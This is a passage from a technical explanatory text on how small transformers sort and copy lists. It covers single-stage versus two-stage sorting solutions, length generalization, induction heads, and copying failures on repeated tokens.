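The causal model still failed on 3.2% of hard lists after this change, so scarce examples were not the only cause. The model's small size also contributed. Clipping individual losses at 0.02, to encourage good overall performance instead of perfection, raised accuracy to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on hard ones. A larger model, with vectors of 300 entries instead of 56, reached about 99.9% accuracy without clipping, and clipping removed the last observed errors. Qi and Zhong do not know whether this was luck. A larger model of the same design can sort these lists, so the small model's failures do not reflect a strict limit like the one in the proof.

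Adding repeated values to the training data does not always help. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers whose restricted design lets researchers extract the learned computation as Python code. One sorting program scored 100% on sampled tests but turned 3 3 3 3 3 3 into 1 3 3 3 3 3. Only 19,530 lists of up to six numbers from 0 to 4 exist, so Lee and colleagues could test retrained models on all of them. Each row of the table covers five random seeds.

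| Training data | Failures per model | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random lists | 4 to 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% lists with many repeats | 31 to 262 | 101.4 |
| 30% lists with many repeats | 16 to 579 | 229.8 |
| 45% lists with many repeats | 33 to 76 | 47.8 |
| Varied ordinary lists kept, 30% hard cases added | 0 to 68 | 15.0 |
| Varied ordinary lists kept, 50% hard cases added | 1 to 22 | 11.6 |

The 45% mixture corrected all five lists of six identical numbers for every seed, but caused more failures elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suggest that the many repetitive examples had displaced varied ones. Keeping the varied lists and adding hard cases produced one model with no failures, but this was the best of about 30 exploratory runs, and the average was no better than with ordinary data.

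The same remedy eliminated all errors on another task, in which the model must report how often each value occurs. One model got 42 of 335,922 inputs wrong, and each of these inputs contained a value that occurred six or seven times. The training data had contained no example with the answer seven, so seven was not among the model's possible outputs. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts, all five retrained models answered every input correctly.

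A third task is to list values from most to least frequent, breaking ties by first appearance. A larger model trained on more data with more ties reached 57.6% sequence accuracy, up from 16.5%, but the test set also changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct answer is 4 3 1, but the original program gave 4 4 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but this count lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, which put a second 4 ahead of the 3. The retrained program correctly counted two 3s in the same list but also got the answer wrong, giving 4 1 1.

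## Two ways of sorting in two-layer transformers

One attention layer is enough to sort distinct numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained many two-layer models that differed only in their random initial weights. Some did not need the second attention layer, while others could not sort without it. Both kinds sort random lists of the training length perfectly, but only the models that need both layers can also sort much longer lists.

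Each layer of the standard model has one attention head and an MLP. The model has no positional encoding and usually trains on lists of 16 distinct numbers. Training takes 60,000 batches of 4,096 new lists, or about 250 million lists. With 256 possible values there are about $10^{25}$ different sets of 16, so these models cannot have memorised the answers.

The main test is to delete the second attention layer and keep everything else, including the second MLP. Sequence accuracy then stays at 100% for some seeds and drops to about zero for the others, with very few intermediate results. Deleting the first attention layer instead reduces every model's accuracy to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues call models that still sort without the second attention layer single-stage solutions, and models that fail without it two-stage solutions.

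They then tested the models on lists of every length from 2 to the size of the vocabulary. The two-stage models' token accuracy stays almost perfect throughout, while the single-stage models' accuracy falls as the lists grow.

Seeds can split into two groups on other tasks too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the accuracies formed a high and a low cluster. Both clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, so strict scoring alone did not create them. One or two training runs would not have reliably shown what these models can learn.

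### Longer lists have smaller gaps

Gatmiry and colleagues explain the difference through the gaps between neighbouring values. Suppose a list contains $K$ distinct values drawn at random from 1 to $N$. The values divide the distance from 0 to $N+1$ into $K+1$ stretches, which all have the same average length, so

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The probability that any given gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$. With $N = 256$, both figures change quickly as lists grow:

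| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 256 must contain every value, so it consists of consecutive integers, with all gaps equal to 1. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on random lists of 16 and still be bad at lists of 256. This is true of single-stage models, which already have trouble with consecutive integers at length 16, but not of two-stage models.

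Training lists often contain a small gap but rarely have several in a row. A list of 16 has 15 gaps, about one of which is a gap of 1 on average, so a model that always failed at these gaps could not score 100%. The probability that two neighbouring gaps are both 1 is $K(K-1)/N(N-1)$, or about 0.4%, and for three it is about 0.02%. A head that has to choose between 102 and 103 after 101 has two close candidates. In a long list it also has 104, 105, 106 and many more, all with similar scores, which is probably harder than choosing between two.

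Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) had already seen both problems in *Neural Execution Engines*. They trained a transformer to sort up to eight integers between 0 and 255, and its accuracy was below 10% on lists of 100. The model often confused close values such as 53 and 54. After the eighth output, its attention also blurred, and it often repeated the same number. They added a learned mask that hides numbers the model has already written, and the modified model sorted lists of 100 without error. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems by noting that longer lists contain more close values.

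### Lists built to make the models fail

To test the account, Gatmiry and colleagues varied the length of the training lists from 4 to 64, kept the vocabulary at 256, and built two kinds of difficult list.

In the first kind, some of the numbers form a run of consecutive integers and the rest lie outside it. The score counts only the steps inside the run. Two-stage models trained on 12 or more numbers make no mistakes on runs of any length. Single-stage models trained on 32 numbers get 89% of the steps right when the entire list is one run. If errors were independent, about 3% of such lists would be entirely correct at that rate. Single-stage models trained on 64 numbers, whose training lists contain small gaps much more often, make no mistakes either.

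The second kind contains a pair of neighbours $v$ and $v+g$ with nothing between them, and is scored only on the step from $v$ to $v+g$. All the models handle gaps below 16. For larger gaps, each model works up to some limit and then fails abruptly. The limit is usually higher for two-stage models. It falls as the training length increases, because long training lists rarely contain large gaps. McDougall's sorting model had the same weakness.

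These tests support the idea that a model sorts well where it had practice in training. They also show that a model can use both layers and still fail to generalize to longer lists. Every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorts lists of up to 256 numbers essentially perfectly, but none of those trained on shorter lists does.

### How the two layers share the work

Gatmiry and colleagues propose that in two-stage models the first attention layer deals with small gaps and the second with large ones. They give three pieces of evidence.

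As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the input list and more to SEP and to numbers already in the output, which cannot be the next value.

The effect of deleting the second layer also depends on the gap. Sequence accuracy falls to zero because one wrong step makes the whole list wrong, but token accuracy at gaps of 1 stays at 100% for most two-stage seeds and drops for a minority. In a finer breakdown, success at a gap of 1 can also depend on the current value. Accuracy there is near chance for small values, climbs steeply around 150 and is close to 1 above 250. At a gap of 50, it is near zero for every value.

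The third piece of evidence comes from forcing attention. In 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 from a vocabulary of 512, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer's attention along the direct route, which bypasses the second attention layer, and separately forced the second layer's attention. At a gap of 1, the success of both interventions varies greatly between seeds, and in about 20% of cases either one alone can switch the prediction. At a gap of 20, forcing the first layer's attention along the direct route has almost no effect, while forcing the second layer's attention works nearly every time.

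Deletion and forcing tests show that the balance between the layers shifts with the gap. One hypothesis is that this division of labour is why two-stage models can sort long lists. The best support comes from models trained on only four numbers, which differ widely in how far they generalize. Among these, models whose first layer attends more to the input at gaps of 1 are more accurate on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77. However, something else that varies with the seed could cause both the higher attention and the higher accuracy.

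### An upper bound from the first layer

At gaps of ordinary size, the second layer attends most to the correct next value about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer's rough answer helps the second by giving it an upper bound.

Suppose the current number is 250 and the list also contains 262, 270 and 400. The first layer might attend mostly to 262 and partly to 270. If the second layer's query includes this information, the second layer just has to find the smallest candidate between 250 and roughly 270, so its scores need to be in the right order only within that range. A one-layer model doesn't have this information, so each row of its QK table has to rank candidates across a much wider range.

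To look for this effect, they considered the simplified case in which the first layer puts all its attention on one token. The second layer's score then depends on four tokens:

$$s(z,x,t,y) = q(z,x) \cdot k(t,y)$$

Here $z$ is the current token, $x$ is the token it attended to in the first layer, $t$ is the candidate, and $y$ is the token that the candidate attended to. The scores depend strongly on $x$ and hardly at all on $y$, and the high scores lie in a band between $z$ and $x$, as the hypothesis predicts.

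They then set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to different values. The key the second layer attends to most usually lies between 250 and the forced value. It rises with the forced value but levels off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention among two to four numbers, the second layer's attention depended mostly on the smallest of them. This would be useful in sorting, because the model has to pick the smallest candidate.

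This intervention is good evidence that the first layer influences where the second layer attends. It is less certain that this influence makes the second layer more accurate. The effect also breaks down when the forced value is very close to the current one, and in the longest lists the next value is always very close. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore propose the upper bound mainly for intermediate gaps and moderately long lists, and use the division by gap size to explain the rest. A direct test would remove the information about $x$ from the second layer's query and measure how much accuracy the model loses at each length.

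They also measured the candidate set at each step by counting the keys that receive more than 4% of the attention. At the training length, both layers of a two-stage model have about 1.5 such keys on average, compared with 3.6 for the first layer of a single-stage model. At eight times the training length, the first layer has 3.1 in the two-stage model and 8.7 in the single-stage model. The count grows faster in the two-stage model's second layer than in its first, reaching about 6 at sixteen times the training length.

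Softmax attention tends to spread out as lists grow, and a smaller candidate set means that less attention has gone to wrong numbers. The count is only a rough measure, though, because attention weights add up to one. At most 24 keys can exceed the 4% threshold, and very diffuse attention would produce no candidates.

### What determines which solution a model learns

Small changes to the initial weights can decide the outcome. Gatmiry and colleagues draw these weights at random with a chosen standard deviation, the initialization scale, which they can set separately for each layer. For each combination below they trained 100 models on lists of 16 from a vocabulary of 128:

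| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They think the layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and so develops structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second. This explanation fits their observation that the second layer of a single-stage model almost never attends to the number the model predicts. However, they did not track the layers through training to confirm the explanation.

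Steering has a drawback, because at a second-layer scale of 0.013 all the models are two-stage but some generalize less well than others. The worst relied more on the second layer and less on the first, so it had lost some of the division of labour between them. Changing both scales together has less predictable effects. Very small scales give roughly equal numbers of each solution, and very large ones give almost only single-stage models. In between, the more common solution changes from one scale to another.

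Vocabulary size and model width also affect whether a model is single-stage or two-stage. With a vocabulary of 64, nearly all models are single-stage, and with 512 most are two-stage. Increasing the width has the opposite effect. Every model that learns the task is two-stage when its vectors have 32 entries, and none is when they have 80. Gatmiry and colleagues infer that models learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for a single layer of the given width. As a result, widening a one-head model can make it worse at sorting long lists, even though the extra width should make sorting easier.

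Deeper models have more than two possible outcomes. Among 50 four-layer models with equal scales, some needed two attention layers, some three and some all four, but none worked with only the first. Halving the scale of the last three layers produced 14 models that needed only the first. These 14 failed on long lists, while all the others succeeded. The explanation for two-layer models does not fully apply to deeper ones, which show no clear division by gap and whose candidate sets do not shrink from layer to layer.

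### Two heads are also enough

The failure on long lists disappears when a layer has two heads. Gatmiry and colleagues trained one-layer models with 64-entry vectors on lists of 16, and only the models with two heads could sort longer lists. The researchers also trained two-layer models with two heads per layer, in a set-up that made every model single-stage, and all of those generalized too. Models with two layers and two heads generalized at every width and initialization scale the researchers tried.

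This limits the main result. A second attention layer enables length generalization in sorting when each layer has only one head, but using more heads in a single layer can also enable it. Explanations that depend on one layer passing information to the next, such as the upper bound, therefore cannot account for the success of a one-layer model.

How the two heads cooperate is unclear. In a one-layer model with two heads, deleting either head removes most of the accuracy, even when each would be large enough to do the task alone. The heads might divide the work by gap, as the two layers seem to, or split the vocabulary into ranges, as in the Urdshals' models. Forcing the attention of each head at different gaps and current values could distinguish these possibilities.

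Extra heads cannot always replace depth. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, where wider models have more heads, one-layer models are perfect at the training lengths but fail on longer numbers, however wide they are.

### An earlier study with repeated values

Even transformers with two layers of 16 heads each can fail to sort lists that contain repeats. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained such models, also without positional encodings, on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100. The models' sequence accuracy on lists of 100 numbers was below 1%. Increasing the training set from 1 million to 160 million examples raised accuracy at length 50 from 64% to nearly 90%, but did not improve it at length 100. Models with 4, 8 or 12 layers did no better at length 100.

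Their remedy was to train the same model on a second, simpler task. Given a list and one of its elements, the model had to name the element that follows it in sorted order. The auxiliary lists were no longer than the ordinary ones. Accuracy at length 100, with 160 million examples, depended on both the auxiliary task and the presence of extra repeats:

| Training | Ordinary lists | 10% of lists with extra repeats |
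|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | below 1% | close to 0% |
| Sorting and naming the next element | 52.4% | 92.6% |

The extra repeats probably help because longer lists contain more repeats. In training, 80% of the lists had only two to five numbers, and about one in twenty of those would contain a repeat. A random list of 100 numbers has only about 63 different values, so more than a third of its elements are repeats. The mean gap also shrinks as lists get longer. These differences make Awasthi and Gupta's test harder than the one Gatmiry and colleagues used, as does measuring sequence accuracy rather than token accuracy.

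Not every related task helped. Training the model to complete a run of identical numbers improved it marginally, and training it to decide which of two numbers occurs less often made it worse than training with no auxiliary task. Combining all three tasks gave mixed or negative results.

To find out why, Awasthi and Gupta compared the vectors inside a model with its embedding and unembedding vectors to see which tokens they most resembled. For the list 5 17 43 78 92, the vector at the input 43 continues to resemble 43. At SEP, the vector after the first attention layer most resembles the smallest number, 5. When 43 is the latest output, the vector after the second attention layer resembles both 43 and the next number, 78. The final MLP then removes most of the resemblance to 43, and the model predicts 78.

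The useful auxiliary task trains this last step, and models trained on it show both patterns more reliably at unseen lengths. Awasthi and Gupta conjecture that an auxiliary task helps when it matches the procedure a network already tends to learn. The comparison shows what information is present at each stage, but they did not alter the vectors to test how the model uses it.

They also proved that a two-layer model with two heads per layer can sort lists with repeated numbers, and their construction avoids the limit on one-layer models from the last section. The first layer gives input and output tokens different vectors. In the second layer, one head checks whether the input has more copies of the current number than the output, which doesn't require the exact counts. The other head looks up the next larger value. For the list 2 2 5, the input has one more 2 than the output after the first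 step, so the model writes another 2. After the second step the counts are equal, so it writes the 5.

The construction multiplies the attention scores by a number proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Adding such a learned multiplier to the real models raised accuracy at length 100 from 0% to 45.2% without the auxiliary task, and from 52.4% to 64.8% with it. The multiplier helped less with adding one to a number. Models trained on up to 10 digits got 0.3% of 20-digit numbers right with ordinary training, 0.5% when they also had to output the carries, and 4% with the multiplier.

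Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, extended the approach by making the auxiliary examples longer than those of the main task. Models trained to add numbers up to 16 digits long could often add longer ones if they also learned to subtract numbers up to 32 digits long. An unrelated task with inputs of the same length did not help, so exposure to long inputs was not enough. The results again varied a lot between seeds.

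### Finding a minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues repeated their experiment on two other tasks that need only one attention layer. In the first, the model must find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. They chose an initialization scale at which both kinds of solution were about equally common. Here the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

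Two-stage models make mistakes when many values are close to the minimum. Single-stage models make fewer mistakes on such lists but more on lists with repeated values. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer may help create the larger score margin needed when a competing value appears many times.

The weakness of the two-stage models shows up much more often in longer lists, probably because the numbers are more crowded. The average distance from the minimum to the next number is about 240 in a list of 16 and only 16 in a list of 256. Repeats also become more common, but the harmful ones are copies of a value just above the minimum. In a random list of 256, the second-smallest number has another copy only about 6% of the time.

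The other task is to make change greedily. Given a set of coin denominations and a target amount, the model must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that does not exceed what is left, and write down each remainder. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 15, the correct output is 3, 2, 1, 0. Three 5s would use fewer coins, but the model must follow the greedy rule. Each step resembles the next-larger lookup in reverse, followed by a subtraction.

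Among models trained on sets of eight coins, those that depend more on the second layer tend to do better with larger sets, as in sorting, but the relationship is weaker. These models also don't fall into two clear groups as the sorting models do, because many lose only part of their accuracy without the second layer.

### Simpler solutions and better generalization

Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not predict how a model behaves outside its training distribution. A common intuition in machine learning is that training favours simple solutions and that simple solutions generalize better. If simpler means using fewer attention layers, minimum-finding fits the claim about generalization, but one-head sorting contradicts it.

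Earlier work found that a preference for simplicity can do harm. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that could use several features of the data but relied only on the simplest. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that this preference can become extreme in a certain type of small network. This preference may be one source of shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but not in more varied situations. A single-stage sorter is a mild example, because its procedure works well enough when numbers are widely spaced but fails when they are close together.

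Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical theorems behind the intuition concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. A less flexible class gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. There is no comparable theorem showing that the simpler of two individual models will generalize better. The single-stage and two-stage sorters have the same architecture and therefore belong to the same class, so the theorems give no reason to expect either to generalize better. The theorems also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not true of longer lists.

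The sorting result does not support the opposite rule, that more complex solutions generalize better, because a one-layer model with two heads also sorts long lists and uses fewer layers than a two-stage model. Layer count is also only one measure of complexity. The local learning coefficient, which the Urdshals used to compare solutions in their sorting models, might rank the single-stage and two-stage solutions differently.

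## Copying a list by matching content

Copying, unlike sorting, depends on the order of the input. After writing the first $k$ letters of a list, a model must find letter $k+1$ in the input, which it can do by position or by content.

Position-based copying uses a constant distance within each list. If the input has $L$ letters followed by SEP, the output copy of $x_k$ is at position $L+1+k$. The next letter to write, $x_{k+1}$, is at position $k+1$ in the input, which is always $L$ places back. A head that reads the token $L$ places back can therefore copy any list of length $L$, whatever it contains. However, the distance changes with the list's length. A head that has learned to look four places back copies D B A C correctly, but it starts copying a five-letter list at the second letter.

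To copy a list by matching content, the model finds the earlier occurrence of the letter it just wrote and copies the letter that followed it. This works for lists of any length, but only if the model can tell which earlier occurrence is the right one.

### The induction head

A single QK table cannot do this. When the model has just written D and the input contains D B, the head should attend to the B, but a B gets the same score from a D wherever it stands. Two-layer models can solve the problem with what Elhage and colleagues call an induction head:

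1. In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the current vector. The vector at the B now contains both B and its predecessor, D.
2. In the second layer, another head compares the current token with these stored predecessors. It attends to the position where the two are the same.
3. The OV circuit of the second head copies the token at that position, here the B.

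If $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ is the product $W_O W_V$ of the first-layer head and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ belongs to the second-layer head, the important part of the score is

$$s_{ij} \approx x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{j-1}$$

The score for position $j$ depends on the token at $j-1$. With embeddings at both ends, the product becomes a token-by-token table, and large positive values on its diagonal mean the head attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current one. The first step of content-based copying still needs positional information, but only about which tokens are adjacent, and that doesn't change with the length of the list.

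Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. They tested the heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row. The heads still attended to the right places, so they were not relying on which words usually follow each other. When a token has no earlier occurrence, the heads attend to the start of the text and have little effect.

The first step also appears in deeper models. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained three 12-layer transformers to follow chains of pairs, such as from A to B and then to C. In each model, the first useful head linked the two tokens of every pair, but the later heads differed between models.

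### Distinct letters and a repeated letter

Suppose a start token comes before the list D B A C. After the first layer, the input looks like this:

| Token | D | B | A | C | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored predecessor | start | D | B | A | C |

At SEP, the model has to treat SEP as equivalent to the start token, which leads it to the D. The D then matches the predecessor stored at the B, the B matches the one at the A, and the A matches the one at the C. After the C, the match is at SEP, which the model can use as a sign that the list is complete.

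Now take the list A B A C. Both the B and the C have an A as their stored predecessor. The output also becomes part of the sequence, so the letters already written compete for attention:

| Sequence so far | Current letter | Letters with a matching predecessor | Correct next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A C SEP A | A | B, C | B |
| A B A C SEP A B | B | A | A |
| A B A C SEP A B A | A | B, C, B | C |

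In the first row, B and C tie. If the model writes B, then in the third row B has two matches and C has one, because the B in the output also follows an A. A head that weights all matches equally puts two thirds of its attention on B, so the model writes A B A B instead of A B A C. Each further B adds another match, so the model may keep repeating the pair.

One more letter of context solves the problem in the third row. The last two letters are B A, and only the C follows B A.

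### Matching several tokens

How much context a model needs depends on how often strings of letters repeat. A list of length $L$ has about $L^2/2$ pairs of positions. If the letters are random and there are $V$ of them, the strings of $n$ letters at two positions are identical with probability $1/V^n$. The expected number of repeats is therefore about

$$\frac{L^2}{2V^n}$$

With 26 letters, this gives:

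| Letters matched | Repeats in a list of 100 | Repeats in a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 19,231 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 740 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Matching one more letter lets the list be $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$ times longer with the same expected number of repeats. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) constructs a two-layer transformer and proves that it copies any list without repeated $n$-letter strings, using vectors whose size grows only in proportion to $n \log V$. It can therefore copy random lists whose length grows exponentially with $n$.

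The construction uses averages to give each position its last $n$ tokens. Some first-layer heads attend equally to every position in a short window and ignore the rest. Three times the average of the last three vectors, minus twice the average of the last two, equals the third-last vector. Windows of different sizes recover the other tokens in the same way. The second layer compares the current string of $n$ tokens with the string before each input position. A full match scores $n$ and any partial match scores less, so multiplying all the scores by a large number puts nearly all the attention on the full match. The first few outputs don't have enough context, so the construction finds them by counting positions after the start token and after SEP.

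### What trained models match

To see whether transformers learn this procedure, Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. These models are far larger than the sorting ones, and the evidence comes from their behaviour instead of their weights.

In one test, the researchers planted a second copy of an $n$-letter string in each list, usually with a different letter after it. Accuracy hardly changed for strings of up to four letters but began to fall at five. A model that matches five letters should behave this way, because when only four letters repeat, it can use the fifth to tell the two places apart.

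Jelassi and colleagues trained models on lists of up to 50 letters, and their best model copied lists of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. That is close to the accuracy of an ideal five-letter matcher and better than four-letter matching could achieve. About 96% of random 1,000-letter lists contain no repeated five-letter string, but only about a third contain no repeated four-letter string.

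The best model used a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads see only the last few tokens and the others have no positional information, as in the construction. Accuracy fell gradually on longer lists for models without positional encodings and for models with ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. Models with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, did much worse.

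Near-perfect copying at twenty times the training length is not typical. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Their accuracy is close to 100% on short strings, then falls abruptly at a length that differs between models. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reported that transformers learn to copy lists longer than those they were trained on much more easily when no token repeats.

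### The comparison with recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a list one token at a time and has a fixed-size memory. If that memory has $S$ possible states, the network can produce at most $S$ different outputs, so it can copy at most $S$ of the $V^L$ possible lists of length $L$ from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Storing a random list of 100 letters takes about 470 bits of memory. A transformer avoids this limit because it can still attend to every input token while it writes.

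Jelassi and colleagues compared their transformers with two recurrent networks, the older LSTM and the newer Mamba, which has a fixed-size memory. On lists of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task. When trained on lists of up to 50 letters, both recurrent networks copied lists of those lengths perfectly, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero on slightly longer lists.

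The memory limit doesn't fully explain such an early failure. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The recurrent networks probably had enough space for slightly longer lists but had not learned to use it.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that recurrent networks have trouble with tasks that require storing the whole list. The model had to find a short string in a list and write what followed it. The recurrent networks did badly on long lists when the string came after the list, but they generalized perfectly when it came first and they could watch for it while reading and ignore the rest.

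### A failure visible in the weights

Models can also fail on repeated letters for a reason other than an ambiguous match. A small experiment used attention-only transformers with one or two layers and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. Every training sequence was a random block of six letters, repeated four times.

In the weights of the direct path, each letter lowered its own logit, which made the models less likely to write the same letter twice in a row. This usually helps, because neighbouring letters in a random block match only one time in 26. But it suggested that blocks such as AABBCC would be difficult. The two-layer model's average loss was indeed higher on such blocks, at 2.31 compared with 1.40 on random blocks. For a one-layer model whose keys included some information from the previous token, it was 2.31 compared with 1.24.

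This is a good example of using weights to find inputs a model handles badly. It is weaker evidence for the exact cause. AABBCC is also ambiguous for a head that matches one letter, because an A can precede either another A or a B. Blocks such as ABACDE, where the repeated letters are not adjacent, would help separate the two explanations.

The fixed block length also lets a model copy by position, and the one-layer model seems to do so. Two of its heads attend to the letter five places back, which is the right distance for blocks of six with no separator. The one-layer and two-layer models had similar losses on ordinary sequences, but when the experimenter gave them two different blocks, the one-layer model was slightly more likely to repeat the second, while the two-layer model was much more likely to repeat the first.

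### How training data favour one method

In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) varied the amount of repetition in the training data. Their task came from ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that builds its replies partly by copying words from the user's sentence. The words were single letters, and the models had eight layers and no positional encodings. Such a model could copy by matching content, or by counting the words it had already written to find the right position.

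Models trained on text with few repeated strings copied similar text well but did badly when strings repeated. Models trained on very repetitive text did poorly on less repetitive text. Training on moderately repetitive text gave the best results across different kinds of text.

Friedman and colleagues then compared the attention scores of two kinds of input token. Some followed the right string but were in the wrong position, while others were in the right position but followed a different string. In models trained on varied text, tokens after the matching string scored higher once that string was at least three tokens long. Only the model that generalized best still gave higher scores to tokens in the right position for the longest strings tested. All the models were somewhat sensitive to content, so they balanced matching by content and matching by position more than they switched cleanly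 between them.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simpler task. A trigger token occurs twice in each sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the same number $\ell$ of irrelevant tokens comes before the first trigger and between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is then at position $T = 2\ell+3$ and the answer at position $(T+1)/2$, so a model can find the answer from position alone. This shortcut fails when the two stretches of irrelevant tokens differ in length.

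Whether the model learns the shortcut depends on how varied $\ell$ is. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of each length, the relevant measure is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

With a single length, $R$ is 1. If all lengths from 10 to 19 are equally likely, $R$ is about 0.14. The model learns to match content when $R$ is below a certain threshold, and it fails on some sequences with unequal stretches when $R$ is above a slightly higher one. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger tokens, so with more triggers, the lengths must vary more for the model to learn to match content.

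The proof covers a one-layer model that receives each token's predecessor as part of its input, so the model doesn't need to perform the first step of an induction head. The proof also assumes one large update to each weight matrix and few trigger tokens relative to the vocabulary size. List copying does not meet that last condition, because any letter can serve as a trigger. However, Kawata and colleagues saw a similar transition in experiments with ordinary training.

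### Long runs and knowing when to stop

In a list of identical letters, every string of context matches almost everywhere. The next letter is easy to choose, but the model also has to stop after the right number of letters. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, trained six-layer models on strings of up to 2,000 letters and counted a copy as correct only if it also ended correctly. The table gives the accuracy for strings close to 2,000 letters, averaged over three seeds. The last row is for a two-layer model that uses a different method.

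| Positional information | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | All letters identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Position hashing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hard-ALiBi, which had worked best for Jelassi and colleagues, copies strings of random letters perfectly but fails almost completely when the letters are all identical. A lack of training examples cannot explain the failure, because 80% of the training strings consisted of runs of repeated letters and another 10% consisted of a single letter repeated throughout.

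Guo and colleagues prove that some of these models must eventually fail. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so if a program keeps adding the same small number to a total, rounding eventually stops the total from changing. As a result, in a model without positional encodings, one more letter in a long enough run has no effect on the logits. If the model correctly writes the last letter, it will write another one instead of stopping. The proof also covers Hard-ALiBi, but not RoPE, which failed too. It assumes that the computer adds the softmax terms one by one from left to right, and it does not show that rounding caused the failures in the table.

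Their fix uses position again, but without the distance $L$. The first layer numbers the input letters by their distance from the start token and the output letters by their distance from the separator. After writing letter $k$, the model looks up the token numbered $k+1$. The output has only reached $k$, so only an input token has this number. Once the whole list is copied, that token is the end-of-input marker, and the model stops.

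Four heads store these numbers by rotating the vectors they read through an angle that depends on distance. The rotations repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 places, so each head records the remainder after division by its own period. The number 17 has remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4, and 18 has 3, 4, 7 and 5. A combination of remainders repeats only after $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$ places.

The trained model seems to rely on these remainders. It was trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, but its average accuracy between 2,008 and 5,000 letters is still at least 98% on all three kinds of string. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings is 0.35%.

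### Copying errors in language models

Large language models have similar problems with repeats. Guo and colleagues tested several models that copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of the same character. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped early, and once returned nothing.

Ordinary repetition causes fewer but less obvious errors. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama and Qwen models copied lists of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, with or without repeats. When copying paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random Latin-like filler text, the models sometimes left out, added or changed words. Almost every error began just after an ambiguous token, meaning one followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. An induction head that matches too little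 context would make this kind of mistake. The evidence is weaker if ambiguous tokens are common in the text, because most errors would then begin after one anyway.

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 to copy lists of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on lists of 101 to 200. Its accuracy remained perfect when all the tokens were different but fell when tokens could repeat. Removing the induction heads from a model fine-tuned on lists of distinct tokens reduced its accuracy to zero.

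## Reversing a list by position or by content

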